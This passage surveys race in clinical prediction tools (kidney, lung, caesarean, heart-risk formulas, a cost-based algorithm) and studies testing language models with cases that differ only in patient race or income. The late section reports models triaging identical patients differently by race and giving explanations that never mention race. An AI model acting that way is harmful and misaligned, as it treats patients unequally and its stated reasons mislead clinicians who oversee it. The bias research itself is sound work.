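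The reply works only if researchers report both figures and say which variables are mediators, as Bundy and colleagues do. Even then, an adjusted ratio of 1.00 is not evidence that discrimination is absent, because hiring discrimination, for example, could have caused some of the income and employment differences that the researchers adjusted for. The objection is therefore strongest against studies that report only the adjusted figure and conclude that race makes no difference.

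### What a shrinking gap means for a model trained on thin data

A model trained to predict early death from age, gender and race, without any social data, will learn the hazard ratio of 1.59 and apply it to every Black adult. It will therefore give a Black adult with none of the eight unfavourable circumstances in the NHANES study a higher risk than a White adult of the same age and gender with six or more. If these circumstances have the same effects in both groups, as Bundy and colleagues found they mostly do, the White adult's risk is actually almost eight times the Black adult's.

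If a gap between racial groups shrinks when more variables are added, the race term in the smaller model partly represents those variables, and that model may fail wherever race is related to them differently. This can happen quickly, as in the English covid-19 data. A model fitted to the first wave would have raised a Black patient's predicted risk of death by about half, even with deprivation, illness and household size included, but there was no detectable excess risk in the second wave.

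Without race, the model would underestimate Black adults' average risk and overestimate White adults', so deleting race would not necessarily fix it. The experiments with social data showed that adding the missing data may not greatly improve how the model ranks patients. A result for one outcome also may not apply to another. Among veterans, race adds little to a prediction of whether a man will survive prostate cancer, but a good deal to a prediction of whether he will get it.

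## What happened when race was removed from tools in use

Professional bodies have removed race from several formulas that doctors use every day. Each removal is a natural experiment, which researchers can study almost as if they had planned it. Training a model with and without race shows how its predictions change. Removing race from a tool in use can also show whether doctors act differently and whether patients end up healthier.

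Showing that a new formula reclassifies patients is different from showing that it improves their health. When a formula changes, some patients cross a threshold immediately, and researchers can count them using existing data. Improvements in health take years to appear, and measuring them requires a comparison group. Horsfall and colleagues note that in 2024 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government research body, asked for fewer simulations and more direct observation of how algorithms affect patients. Most of the evidence on lung, birth and heart formulas still comes from simulation or recalculation. Research that follows real patients is furthest along in kidney disease.

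### Kidney function: the 16% multiplier

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's blood creatinine level, age and sex. This estimate is called the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), and lower values mean worse kidney function. In the United States, a patient can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20.

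The equation that many US laboratories used until 2021 to estimate kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that in earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, but nobody had established the cause. The race term therefore stood for whatever raised creatinine other than worse kidney function.

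The 2021 equation has no race term. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The table applies the old and new equations to 55-year-old men with two slightly different blood results.

| Creatinine | Old equation, Black man | Old equation, other men | 2021 equation, all men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mg/dL | 21.5 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| 3.4 mg/dL | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

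In the first row, the Black man did not qualify for the transplant list under the old equation, although a White man with the same blood result did. Both qualify under the new equation. In the second row, the White man qualified under the old equation but has to wait under the new one. The developers refitted the equation without race, so its estimates fall between the old equation's two estimates, just as a model without group membership predicted 14% for everyone in the invented example.

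The old multiplier could delay a Black patient's place on the transplant list. When a Black man's eGFR reached 20, other men with the same creatinine were already at 17.3. If eGFR calculated without the multiplier falls by 2 units a year, the difference is about 16 months. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and confirmed that they reached 20 sooner when the calculation omitted race. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* puts the delay at nearly two years. It also cites Glenda Roberts, a patient representative on the task force that recommended the new equation, who identifies as Black but whose DNA test put her African ancestry at 48%. Roberts observed that she would have joined the list earlier if her record had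 listed her as White.

### What the new kidney equation gets wrong

Critics of the change point to its errors, which researchers can check by measuring filtration directly. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) did this for several equations in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. Each entry in the table is the median error. The last row comes from *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, which uses the same validation data and was published by NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute.

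| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The 2021 creatinine equation is about as far off as the old one for Black participants, but in the opposite direction, and it is worse for everyone else. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear, or to turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney. One that is too high can delay a diagnosis. *Clinical impact of the refit CKD-EPI 2021 creatinine-based eGFR* gives critics further support. It covers 33,889 patients whose doctors had ordered a direct measurement of kidney function. Among the Black patients, the old equation was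 only 1.3 units too low, but deleting its race multiplier made it 8.8 units too low.

The two studies differ on whether the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, probably because they measured different kinds of patients. In both, deleting the multiplier was the least accurate choice for Black patients. Consumer Reports describes a study of more than 56,000 Boston-area patients that produced a widely reported figure for this deletion, which would have moved a third of Black patients to a more severe stage of kidney disease. Deleting the multiplier lowers every Black patient's estimate by 14%, while the 2021 equation lowers the estimate for the man in the first row by only 8%, so the 2021 equation would reclassify fewer people.

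Measuring the unknown factor behind the race term would be better than keeping or deleting the term, but researchers have not found that factor. Physician's Weekly quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* study in which leaving out race caused systematic misclassification even after adjustment for many other influences on creatinine. The alternative is to measure cystatin C, a blood protein that depends much less on whatever separates the groups. Combining it with creatinine almost eliminates the error for Black participants. European laboratory specialists also recommend wider use of cystatin C, but *Cystatin C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that they have kept the older equation without its Black multiplier, partly because it is more accurate for most of their patients.

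All these averages are small compared with the errors for individuals. Researchers usually judge an equation by how many of its estimates fall within 30% of the measured value, and about 85% to 90% do. At an eGFR of 20, a 30% error is 6 units, roughly twice the difference the multiplier made.

### Waiting time given back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022. The following January it ordered every kidney programme to search its list for patients whom the race multiplier had delayed. Under OPTN (2025), a candidate qualifies if the system lists them as Black and an old record shows an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the multiplier. Programmes must also check every new candidate, as Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*.

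From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had waiting time restored, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these candidates had received a kidney by the end of the study. Many would eventually have received one without the policy, so this figure does not measure the policy's effect.

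Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing monthly transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the change. The rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then declined by 0.10 a month. The rate among all other candidates did not jump significantly (0.6 per 1,000) and declined at the same pace. HCPLive (2026) reports that transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group. This supports the researchers' explanation, because waiting time determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor but does not affect who gets one from a living donor.

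This is the best evidence that changing a race-based formula has altered patients' treatment, but it does not show whether they lived longer. It also leaves some doubt about whether other candidates received fewer kidneys as a result, since a kidney given to one candidate cannot go to another. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that other groups had not been harmed. But Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so even if every extra kidney had come from the other candidates' share, the others' transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. A rise in overall transplants at the time could have hidden a loss of that size. Some people would regard such a loss as a fair correction, because the multiplier had given the other candidates an earlier place in the queue.

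The correction depended on old medical records, which were often missing. By Khazanchi's count, fewer than one in three Black candidates regained any waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes what happened to 274 eligible patients at one hospital.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
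| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

People who first learn they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail have no earlier blood test to show, so the policy meant to remedy a biased formula missed many of the patients with the poorest access to care. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, also notes that transplant centres have applied the policy unevenly.

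The OPTN has removed race from its rating of donated kidneys as well. The American Kidney Fund explains that the old index rated kidneys from Black donors as likely to fail sooner, which made surgeons less willing to accept them. The race term probably stood in part for variants of the APOL1 gene that shorten a transplanted kidney's life and occur mainly in people with recent African ancestry. Most Black donors do not carry two copies of these variants, and a laboratory can test for them.

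### Lung function: separate norms

A spirometer measures lung capacity, which a doctor compares with the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, doctors also matched the comparison group by race, which affected how they judged the measurement but not the measurement itself.

Suppose the norm for a White man is 4.00 litres, and the norm for a Black man of the same age and height is 13% lower, the difference found in the 1974 study of asbestos workers. A race-neutral norm halfway between them is 3.74 litres. Suppose also that a result below 80% of the norm counts as impaired.

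| Patient | Result | Share of race-specific norm | Share of race-neutral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.9 litres | 83% | 78% |
| White man | 3.1 litres | 78% | 83% |

The change of norm gives the Black man a diagnosis and takes one away from the White man, though neither man's lungs have changed.

A lower norm for Black patients makes sense if healthy Black people naturally have smaller lungs for their height. Differences in body proportions may explain part of the gap. But lungs keep growing into early adulthood, and Horsfall and colleagues list malnutrition, poor living conditions and limited health care among the causes that early researchers ignored. If such conditions stunted the lungs of the people used to set the norm, a patient with the same damage will look normal.

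In 2023 the American and European societies for lung medicine endorsed the GLI-Global equations, which average across groups, to replace the race-specific GLI-2012 equations. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) applied both sets to data on 369,077 people and projected the results onto the US population. About 12.5 million people would be classified differently for breathing impairment. Impairment in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked would be identified 141% more often among Black people and 69% less often among White people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

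They also compared how well the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death. The differences in AUC were tiny, between −0.008 and 0.011, so the race-specific norms were not clearly better at identifying people at risk, which weakens the case for them. This doesn't show that the race-neutral norms are right, because changing the norm, like adding a race term, barely affects the AUC, even if one norm is badly wrong for one group.

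Whether a lower lung function score helps someone depends on how it is used. A lower score can help a person qualify for disability pay or a place on the lung transplant list. Horsfall and colleagues cite an estimate that race-neutral equations would shorten the wait for a lung by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen it by 1.1 days for White and Hispanic candidates. But surgery to remove lung cancer requires lungs strong enough to lose some tissue, so a lower score can count against a patient. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the race-neutral equations cut referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79% to 53%. Fire services also require good lung function, so more Black applicants could fail the medical test.

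The surgery result came from written cases, and surgeons may order further tests before refusing a real patient. Reusing old thresholds is still a problem, though. If surgeons chose their cut-off when Black patients' scores were higher, some Black patients who would now fall below it used to have the operation and recover. Studying those patients' outcomes would show whether the cut-off should change with the norm.

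### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had one caesarean can plan another or try for a vaginal birth. William Grobman and colleagues published a calculator for this decision in 2007, using data on 7,660 women who had tried for a vaginal birth. Its inputs were age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, whether the reason for the first caesarean was likely to recur, and whether the woman was Black or Hispanic.

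Being Black or Hispanic halved a woman's predicted odds of a vaginal birth after caesarean, about the same effect as having had the first caesarean for a reason likely to recur. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal births and a first caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the published formula gives a 75% chance of success if she is White and 60% if she is Black or Hispanic.

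In their 2020 review of race-adjusted tools, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones pointed out that the research behind the calculator had also linked success to marital status and type of insurance. The calculator included race but left out the other two. Insurance could affect which hospital a woman used and which doctor she saw, and marriage might be related to support during labour or to income. Without them, the race terms would pick up any part of their effects that differed between racial groups. Neither variable would have been an ideal substitute for race, because a formula that discouraged unmarried women from attempting a vaginal birth would be open to the same objection.

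The label is also a problem, because a "failed" attempt usually means that a doctor decided during labour to operate. If doctors were quicker to operate on Black women, the calculator reflected that tendency as a lower predicted chance of success, much as the Boston admission model learned the hospital's decisions. Adding insurance or income as predictors would not have revealed this.

Grobman's team released a new version of the calculator in 2021, based on 11,687 women. It drops race and ethnicity as predictors and adds treatment for long-term high blood pressure. Its AUC is about 0.75, the same as the original's, so the calculator could rank women equally well without race. A developer who had asked in 2007 whether race was necessary might have found a clinical substitute then.

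Equal ranking doesn't guarantee equal calibration. If Black and Hispanic women still have lower success rates than White women with the same inputs, the new calculator will overestimate their chances and underestimate those of White women. An overestimate may lead to more emergency caesareans, which are riskier than planned ones, but it may also help more women have the vaginal birth they want and avoid repeat surgery, which gets riskier each time. Counting births and complications before and after 2021 could show which effect is larger. The development study compared predictions with past births, so it can't show how the new numbers changed anyone's choice.

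### Heart risk: from race to zip code

Doctors use ten-year heart risk to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 estimate this risk and have separate versions for Black and White patients. In *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, Ching, Mohamad and colleagues (2026) note that the equations came from data on 20,338 White and 4,288 African American people, and that everyone else gets the White version. That version overestimates risk for many Asian and Hispanic patients.

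PREVENT, the race-free replacement tested in the HANDLS study in Baltimore, was built on data from more than 3 million people. It adds kidney function as a predictor and, optionally, a social deprivation index for the patient's zip code. The index combines figures on poverty, education, single-parent households and rented housing.

Wright and colleagues calculated both scores for 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Unlike earlier studies of the switch, theirs included the deprivation index for nearly everyone. The average predicted risk fell from 8.5% to 3.8% for Black patients and from 7.5% to 3.6% for White patients. Black patients still had the higher average because of their other risk factors, but the gap shrank from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

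The next table shows how the number of patients eligible for statins changes when PREVENT replaces the older equations, whose threshold stays at 7.5%. It covers the 36,430 patients who were not already taking statins.

| Patients | PREVENT threshold 7.5% | PREVENT threshold 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All | −78.2% | +27.5% |
| Black | −81.2% | −4.7% |
| White | not reported separately | +32.7% |

Most of the fall in the first column has little to do with race. The old equations overestimate risk in modern patients, so a better-calibrated score is lower for almost everyone. Some cardiologists want to compensate with a lower threshold, which would offset the fall that all groups share and leave the part that differs by race. At a threshold of 3%, many more White patients would qualify than before, but slightly fewer Black patients would.

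Adding the deprivation index offset only part of this difference, and it did so by lowering the scores of patients who were not Black, while Black patients' scores stayed about the same. The gap narrowed because other people lost eligibility, so adding the index would not increase the number of Black patients on statins overall.

One might expect that from an area average. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (Reddy, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis from Michigan in which zip codes alone placed 49% of the population in the wrong municipality. Even with a correct address, the index can recover only the part of the old race term that varies between neighbourhoods.

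Whether Black patients are worse off after the change depends on which score predicts their risk more accurately. Reddy and colleagues describe a validation in more than 361,000 patients where PREVENT worked well across racial groups. A 2025 US blood-pressure guideline has adopted PREVENT. But Wright and colleagues cite another multi-ethnic cohort in which it underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic people.

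Statins complicate every such comparison of predicted and observed risk, because treated patients have fewer heart attacks, which makes a prediction that is too low look right. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 Californians for ten years. PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rate overall. But among people who never took a statin and had a predicted risk of 7.5% to 10%, the observed rate of heart attack, stroke or coronary death was 13.5%. The older equations (PCE) were closer for untreated people. This comparison probably exaggerates PREVENT's error, because people who had a heart attack early in the study had little time to start a statin first, and so were more likely to be counted as never treated.

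The effect on health is therefore uncertain in size and, for some patients, in direction. Wright and colleagues cite a projection of 107,000 more heart attacks over ten years if doctors use PREVENT with the old threshold for both statins and blood-pressure drugs. That number comes from a model of the whole population and mostly reflects treating fewer people, not removing race. But statins can cause muscle problems and diabetes, and doctors may have to treat 78 people to prevent one event. Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely to take them than White patients who qualify, and changing the formula will not correct that difference.

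### Britain's choice: ethnicity and deprivation together

British developers made the opposite decision when they added self-identified ethnicity to QRISK2 in 2008. The original QRISK, released a year earlier, already included area deprivation. The current version, QRISK3, uses both rather than treating deprivation as a replacement for ethnicity.

European heart guidelines use their own risk score, SCORE2, which was built from data without ethnicity. They suggest adjusting it with ethnic multipliers derived from QRISK3. Ching and colleagues list these multipliers, and the last column shows the adjusted risk for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%.

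| Group | Multiplier | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | 1.7 | 17% |
| Indian or Bangladeshi | 1.3 | 13% |
| Other Asian | 1.1 | 11% |
| Black Caribbean | 0.85 | 8.5% |
| Black African or Chinese | 0.7 | 7% |

Being Black lowers the cardiovascular risk that QRISK3 predicts in Britain, whereas it usually raised the risk predicted by the American equations. Some of this difference arises because QRISK3 already accounts for deprivation and several illnesses. The two populations also have different histories, and recent migrants are often healthier than the people around them. A race term that changes direction between countries is hard to interpret as a biological constant. It may still be useful for prediction in the country where researchers estimated it, but a London clinic that used the American adjustment could treat the wrong patients.

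The finer categories also help, because a single "Asian" term would average over Pakistani and Chinese patients, whose multipliers differ by a factor of more than two. Dropping ethnicity altogether would average over all patients and harm Pakistani patients most.

Deprivation does not explain all ethnic differences elsewhere either. Singapore's heart score has separate columns for Chinese, Malay and Indian residents. Malay residents have lower incomes and less schooling on average. But Ching and colleagues report that their higher risk of dying from a heart attack outside hospital remained after adjustment for income, education, employment and housing. Unmeasured hardship, diet and inherited risk could all contribute.

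### A biased tool that never used race

The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 did not use race as an input, so its developers had no race variable to remove. Hospitals used the algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help.

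The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, diabetes control and kidney tests showed the same pattern.

The algorithm had used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients had poorer access to care and doctors treated them differently. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared its predictions with its label, cost, would have found little wrong. The same was true of the invented illness that doctors missed more often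 in group B.

Comparing patients by comorbidity revealed the bias because comorbidity was a closer measure of need than cost was. It is still an imperfect check because it misses undiagnosed illness. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured gap of one condition.

The researchers estimated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer to have the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This change did not add race as an input, but the researchers needed patients' recorded race to find the bias.

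These figures also describe reclassification. The study recalculated scores but did not follow patients to see whether the extra help made them healthier. Any health benefit would depend on how well the programme worked and how many people accepted the offer.

### How far removal has gone

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by the health policy organisation KFF. The best-known formulas have changed first. A study reported in For The Record, a magazine for health-records professionals, identified 48 clinical calculators that used race as a predictor. Only seven had been modified, including the kidney, lung, caesarean and heart-risk calculators.

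According to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), race or ethnicity still influenced 42 risk calculators as of March 2025, as well as guidance on 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory tests and one therapy. These counts don't show how often doctors use each tool, so a calculator for a rare disease counts as much as one that runs with every blood test.

An official change can also take years to reach patients. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that US health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. Two hospitals in the same city could therefore give one patient different estimates from the same blood sample.

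Race can also disappear from a formula for administrative reasons. In July 2025, Medicare's administrators stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used this information to rate dialysis centres by comparing each centre's deaths with the number expected for its patients.

Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) describes a simulation that removed race and ethnicity from the calculations, using data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020. Of the centres with the highest shares of Black patients, 27% moved into a better rating category, while about 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with many and few disadvantaged patients nearly vanished.

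On dialysis in the United States, Black patients die at a lower rate than White patients of the same age. Suppose a centre with mostly Black patients has 20 deaths in a year. The centre looks 11% worse than expected if a formula with race predicts 18 deaths, but average if a formula without race predicts 20.

Which rating is fairer depends on why Black patients survive longer on dialysis. If the reason is who reaches dialysis and how healthy they are when they start, the formula with race compares centres more fairly. The formula without race then gives some centres credit for having patients who were already likely to live longer, so a centre could provide worse care than its competitors and still receive an average rating. Medicare has not announced how it will calculate future ratings. Until it does, patients who see a centre's rating improve will not be able to tell whether fewer people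 are dying there.

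## Language models tested with cases that differ only in the patient's description

A clinical formula uses race only if its developers include it. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and responds to whatever text it receives, has no fixed list of inputs. If a doctor pastes in a note that begins "a 47-year-old Black male", race becomes an input unless someone first edits it out of the note.

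### What a paired case can show

Researchers test whether a patient's race or social circumstances affect a language model's answers by giving it the same case twice and changing only that detail. Loring and Powell used a similar design with psychiatrists in 1988. A psychiatrist who remembers one version of a case can't judge another independently, but a language model can be given each version without any memory of the others, so researchers can test the same model on every version of every case.

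If a language model consistently gives different answers to two copies of a case that differ only in the patient's description, the change in wording causes the difference. Unrecorded illness, which could explain the Boston admission model's results, can't explain it. The difference doesn't show which answer would be right for a real patient.

Many changed answers have nothing to do with race or sex. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers, and small changes in wording can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also repeated an older test of racial bias in pain treatment and found that harmless edits produced matching effects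 for four of the five significant demographic differences. Comparing against paraphrases is a strict standard, because paraphrasing a clinical case can slightly alter its meaning.

The number of changed answers is weak evidence of bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that demographic phrases changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), but an irrelevant phrase might have changed nearly as many. The direction of the changes is more informative. Random variation should move answers towards more care about as often as towards less, while a real effect of race should move them mostly one way.

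### Twenty teams and 120 emergency patients

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) wrote short descriptions of 120 cases from the emergency records of the MIMIC-IV database. They made five versions of each description, which differed only in whether the patient was described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no stated race.

They gave the cases to teams of models, an approach some developers hope will cancel out individual mistakes. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, revised their answers twice after seeing some or all of the others', and passed them to a final step that made one decision. Combining five models with four rules for which copies saw which answers gave 20 teams. Each team ran three times, producing 360 Black-White pairs.

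The main outcome was the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The middle columns of the table count the pairs, out of 1,440 per model, in which the median of the five first answers differed. The last column gives the Black-White gap in the final decisions, in triage levels, averaged across each model's four teams.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Final gap |
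|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

On average, all 20 teams gave the Black version more urgent care than the White version, and nearly all did the same for the Hispanic and Asian versions. The gaps were small. In the Qwen3 team whose members saw all the answers, the Black and White versions received the same level of urgency in 331 of 360 pairs. The Black version received a more urgent level in 23 pairs and the White version in 6.

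One case described a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. All five copies put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but after one round of discussion all five chose level 2.

In Wang and colleagues' study, discussion did not reduce the average gap across the 20 teams, which was 0.044 levels both before and after. The evidence is weaker for their claim that every model has some team structure that amplifies its bias. Mistral's four teams should have started with the same gap, because they gave their first answers before any exchange, yet their starting gaps ranged from 0.022 to 0.086. Chance therefore produced differences as large as those the paper attributes to team structure. The teams also all read the same 120 cases, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so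 a few unusual cases could account for much of the agreement between teams.

### Why accuracy checks missed the gap

The racial gap was already in the models' separate answers, so anyone who tested a single model with paired cases could have found it. The checks that miss it look at only one version of each patient or compare accuracy between groups.

For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues could compare the models' answers with the hospital's recorded triage level. The average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 levels in any model. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so a more urgent answer for the Black version was sometimes a correction and sometimes a new mistake. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore show little difference between the groups, even though the models treated otherwise identical patients differently.

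Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In a further test, two of the models had to explain their answers. Their teams' final triage levels differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Testing a single model can also miss differences that arise only during discussion. In ten cases given to one Qwen3 team, the gap between men and women in recommended scans changed after the first exchange, each time in men's favour. But the researchers selected those cases because the gap had changed, and the team's final decisions showed no sex gap.

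Telling the final step to ignore demographics, or hiding race from it, made little difference because the five answers it combined already reflected race. Telling every copy to guard against stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Leaving race out of the text for every copy removes the gap by definition, and in the teams that shared all their answers, it changed the average error by at most about 0.02 levels. So stating race added almost nothing to accuracy in those 60 cases, at least when accuracy is measured against the hospital's own triage decision.

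Wang and colleagues consider the gap harmful even though it favours Black patients, because it makes care depend on identity and can divert staff from other patients. The paired cases can't show whether the models overestimated the urgency of the Black version or underestimated that of the White one. But the models underestimated urgency in general, so they probably rated some White versions too low.

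### Race, income and housing across nine models

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested a wider range of labels in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social and demographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled middle- or low-income.

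These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons. In a sample this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its p-value. But the income result is unlikely to be a reaction to extra words, because every version had an income label and only the label's content changed.

A label's effect can reverse from one medical problem to another. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. A low-income label raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 percentage points (2.1 to 5.8) compared with no label. In the earlier study, a high-income label had raised recommendations for imaging. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's response to a low-income label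 in one task will hold in another.

### Newer models, and studies that find little

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

The most careful negative result concerns pain management. Doctors have often given minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, so a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them with more than one setting. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers compared men and women of four racial groups with a White man who had the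 same symptoms. Some case descriptions stated the patient's race and sex, while others indicated race only through the patient's name.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the researchers could not rule out differences of more than ten percentage points in some comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

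One model rated pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The model rated Todd Walsh's pain much the same as other patients'. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the researchers might have reported a bias against White men.

These results conflict less with *Disparity Laundering* than they seem to, because both studies found a small average shift in the same direction. When Young and Matthews stated race, 15 of 17 model set-ups rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points. The six differences that remained significant after correction within a single model also favoured Black patients. Wang and colleagues treat the shift's consistency across models as evidence, while Young and Matthews warn that models with similar training data do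 not provide independent evidence.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care in 960 answers, though its confidence intervals were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients. In the same test, the system's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies.

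A dental study, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, had GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini assess X-rays. Adding a demographic label changed Claude's diagnosis in 12% of White and 15.5% of Hispanic cases, but the difference between races was not significant. GPT-5.4 changed its advice on further imaging in 2.4% of Black cases and about 1% of others. That difference was significant, the exception among many comparisons.

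Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to identify when a demographic label leads a model to a wrong answer. According to Young and Matthews, *FairMedQA* (2025) tested 12 models on 4,806 pairs of questions and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. But this result doesn't show how a model would treat a patient whose diagnosis is still unclear.

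### Does a model infer what the case leaves out?

A short case rarely mentions income, insurance or housing. Both versions omit the same facts, so the omission can't bias the comparison, but the model's answer may still reflect associations with the stated race in its training texts. If those texts often link Black patients with poverty or poor access to care, the word "Black" could act as a proxy for those circumstances, much as a race term does in a regression that omits income.

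Social labels alone affect some models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance were among the main sources of bias in three Chinese models, one of which recommended transferring uninsured patients more often. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, in which mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

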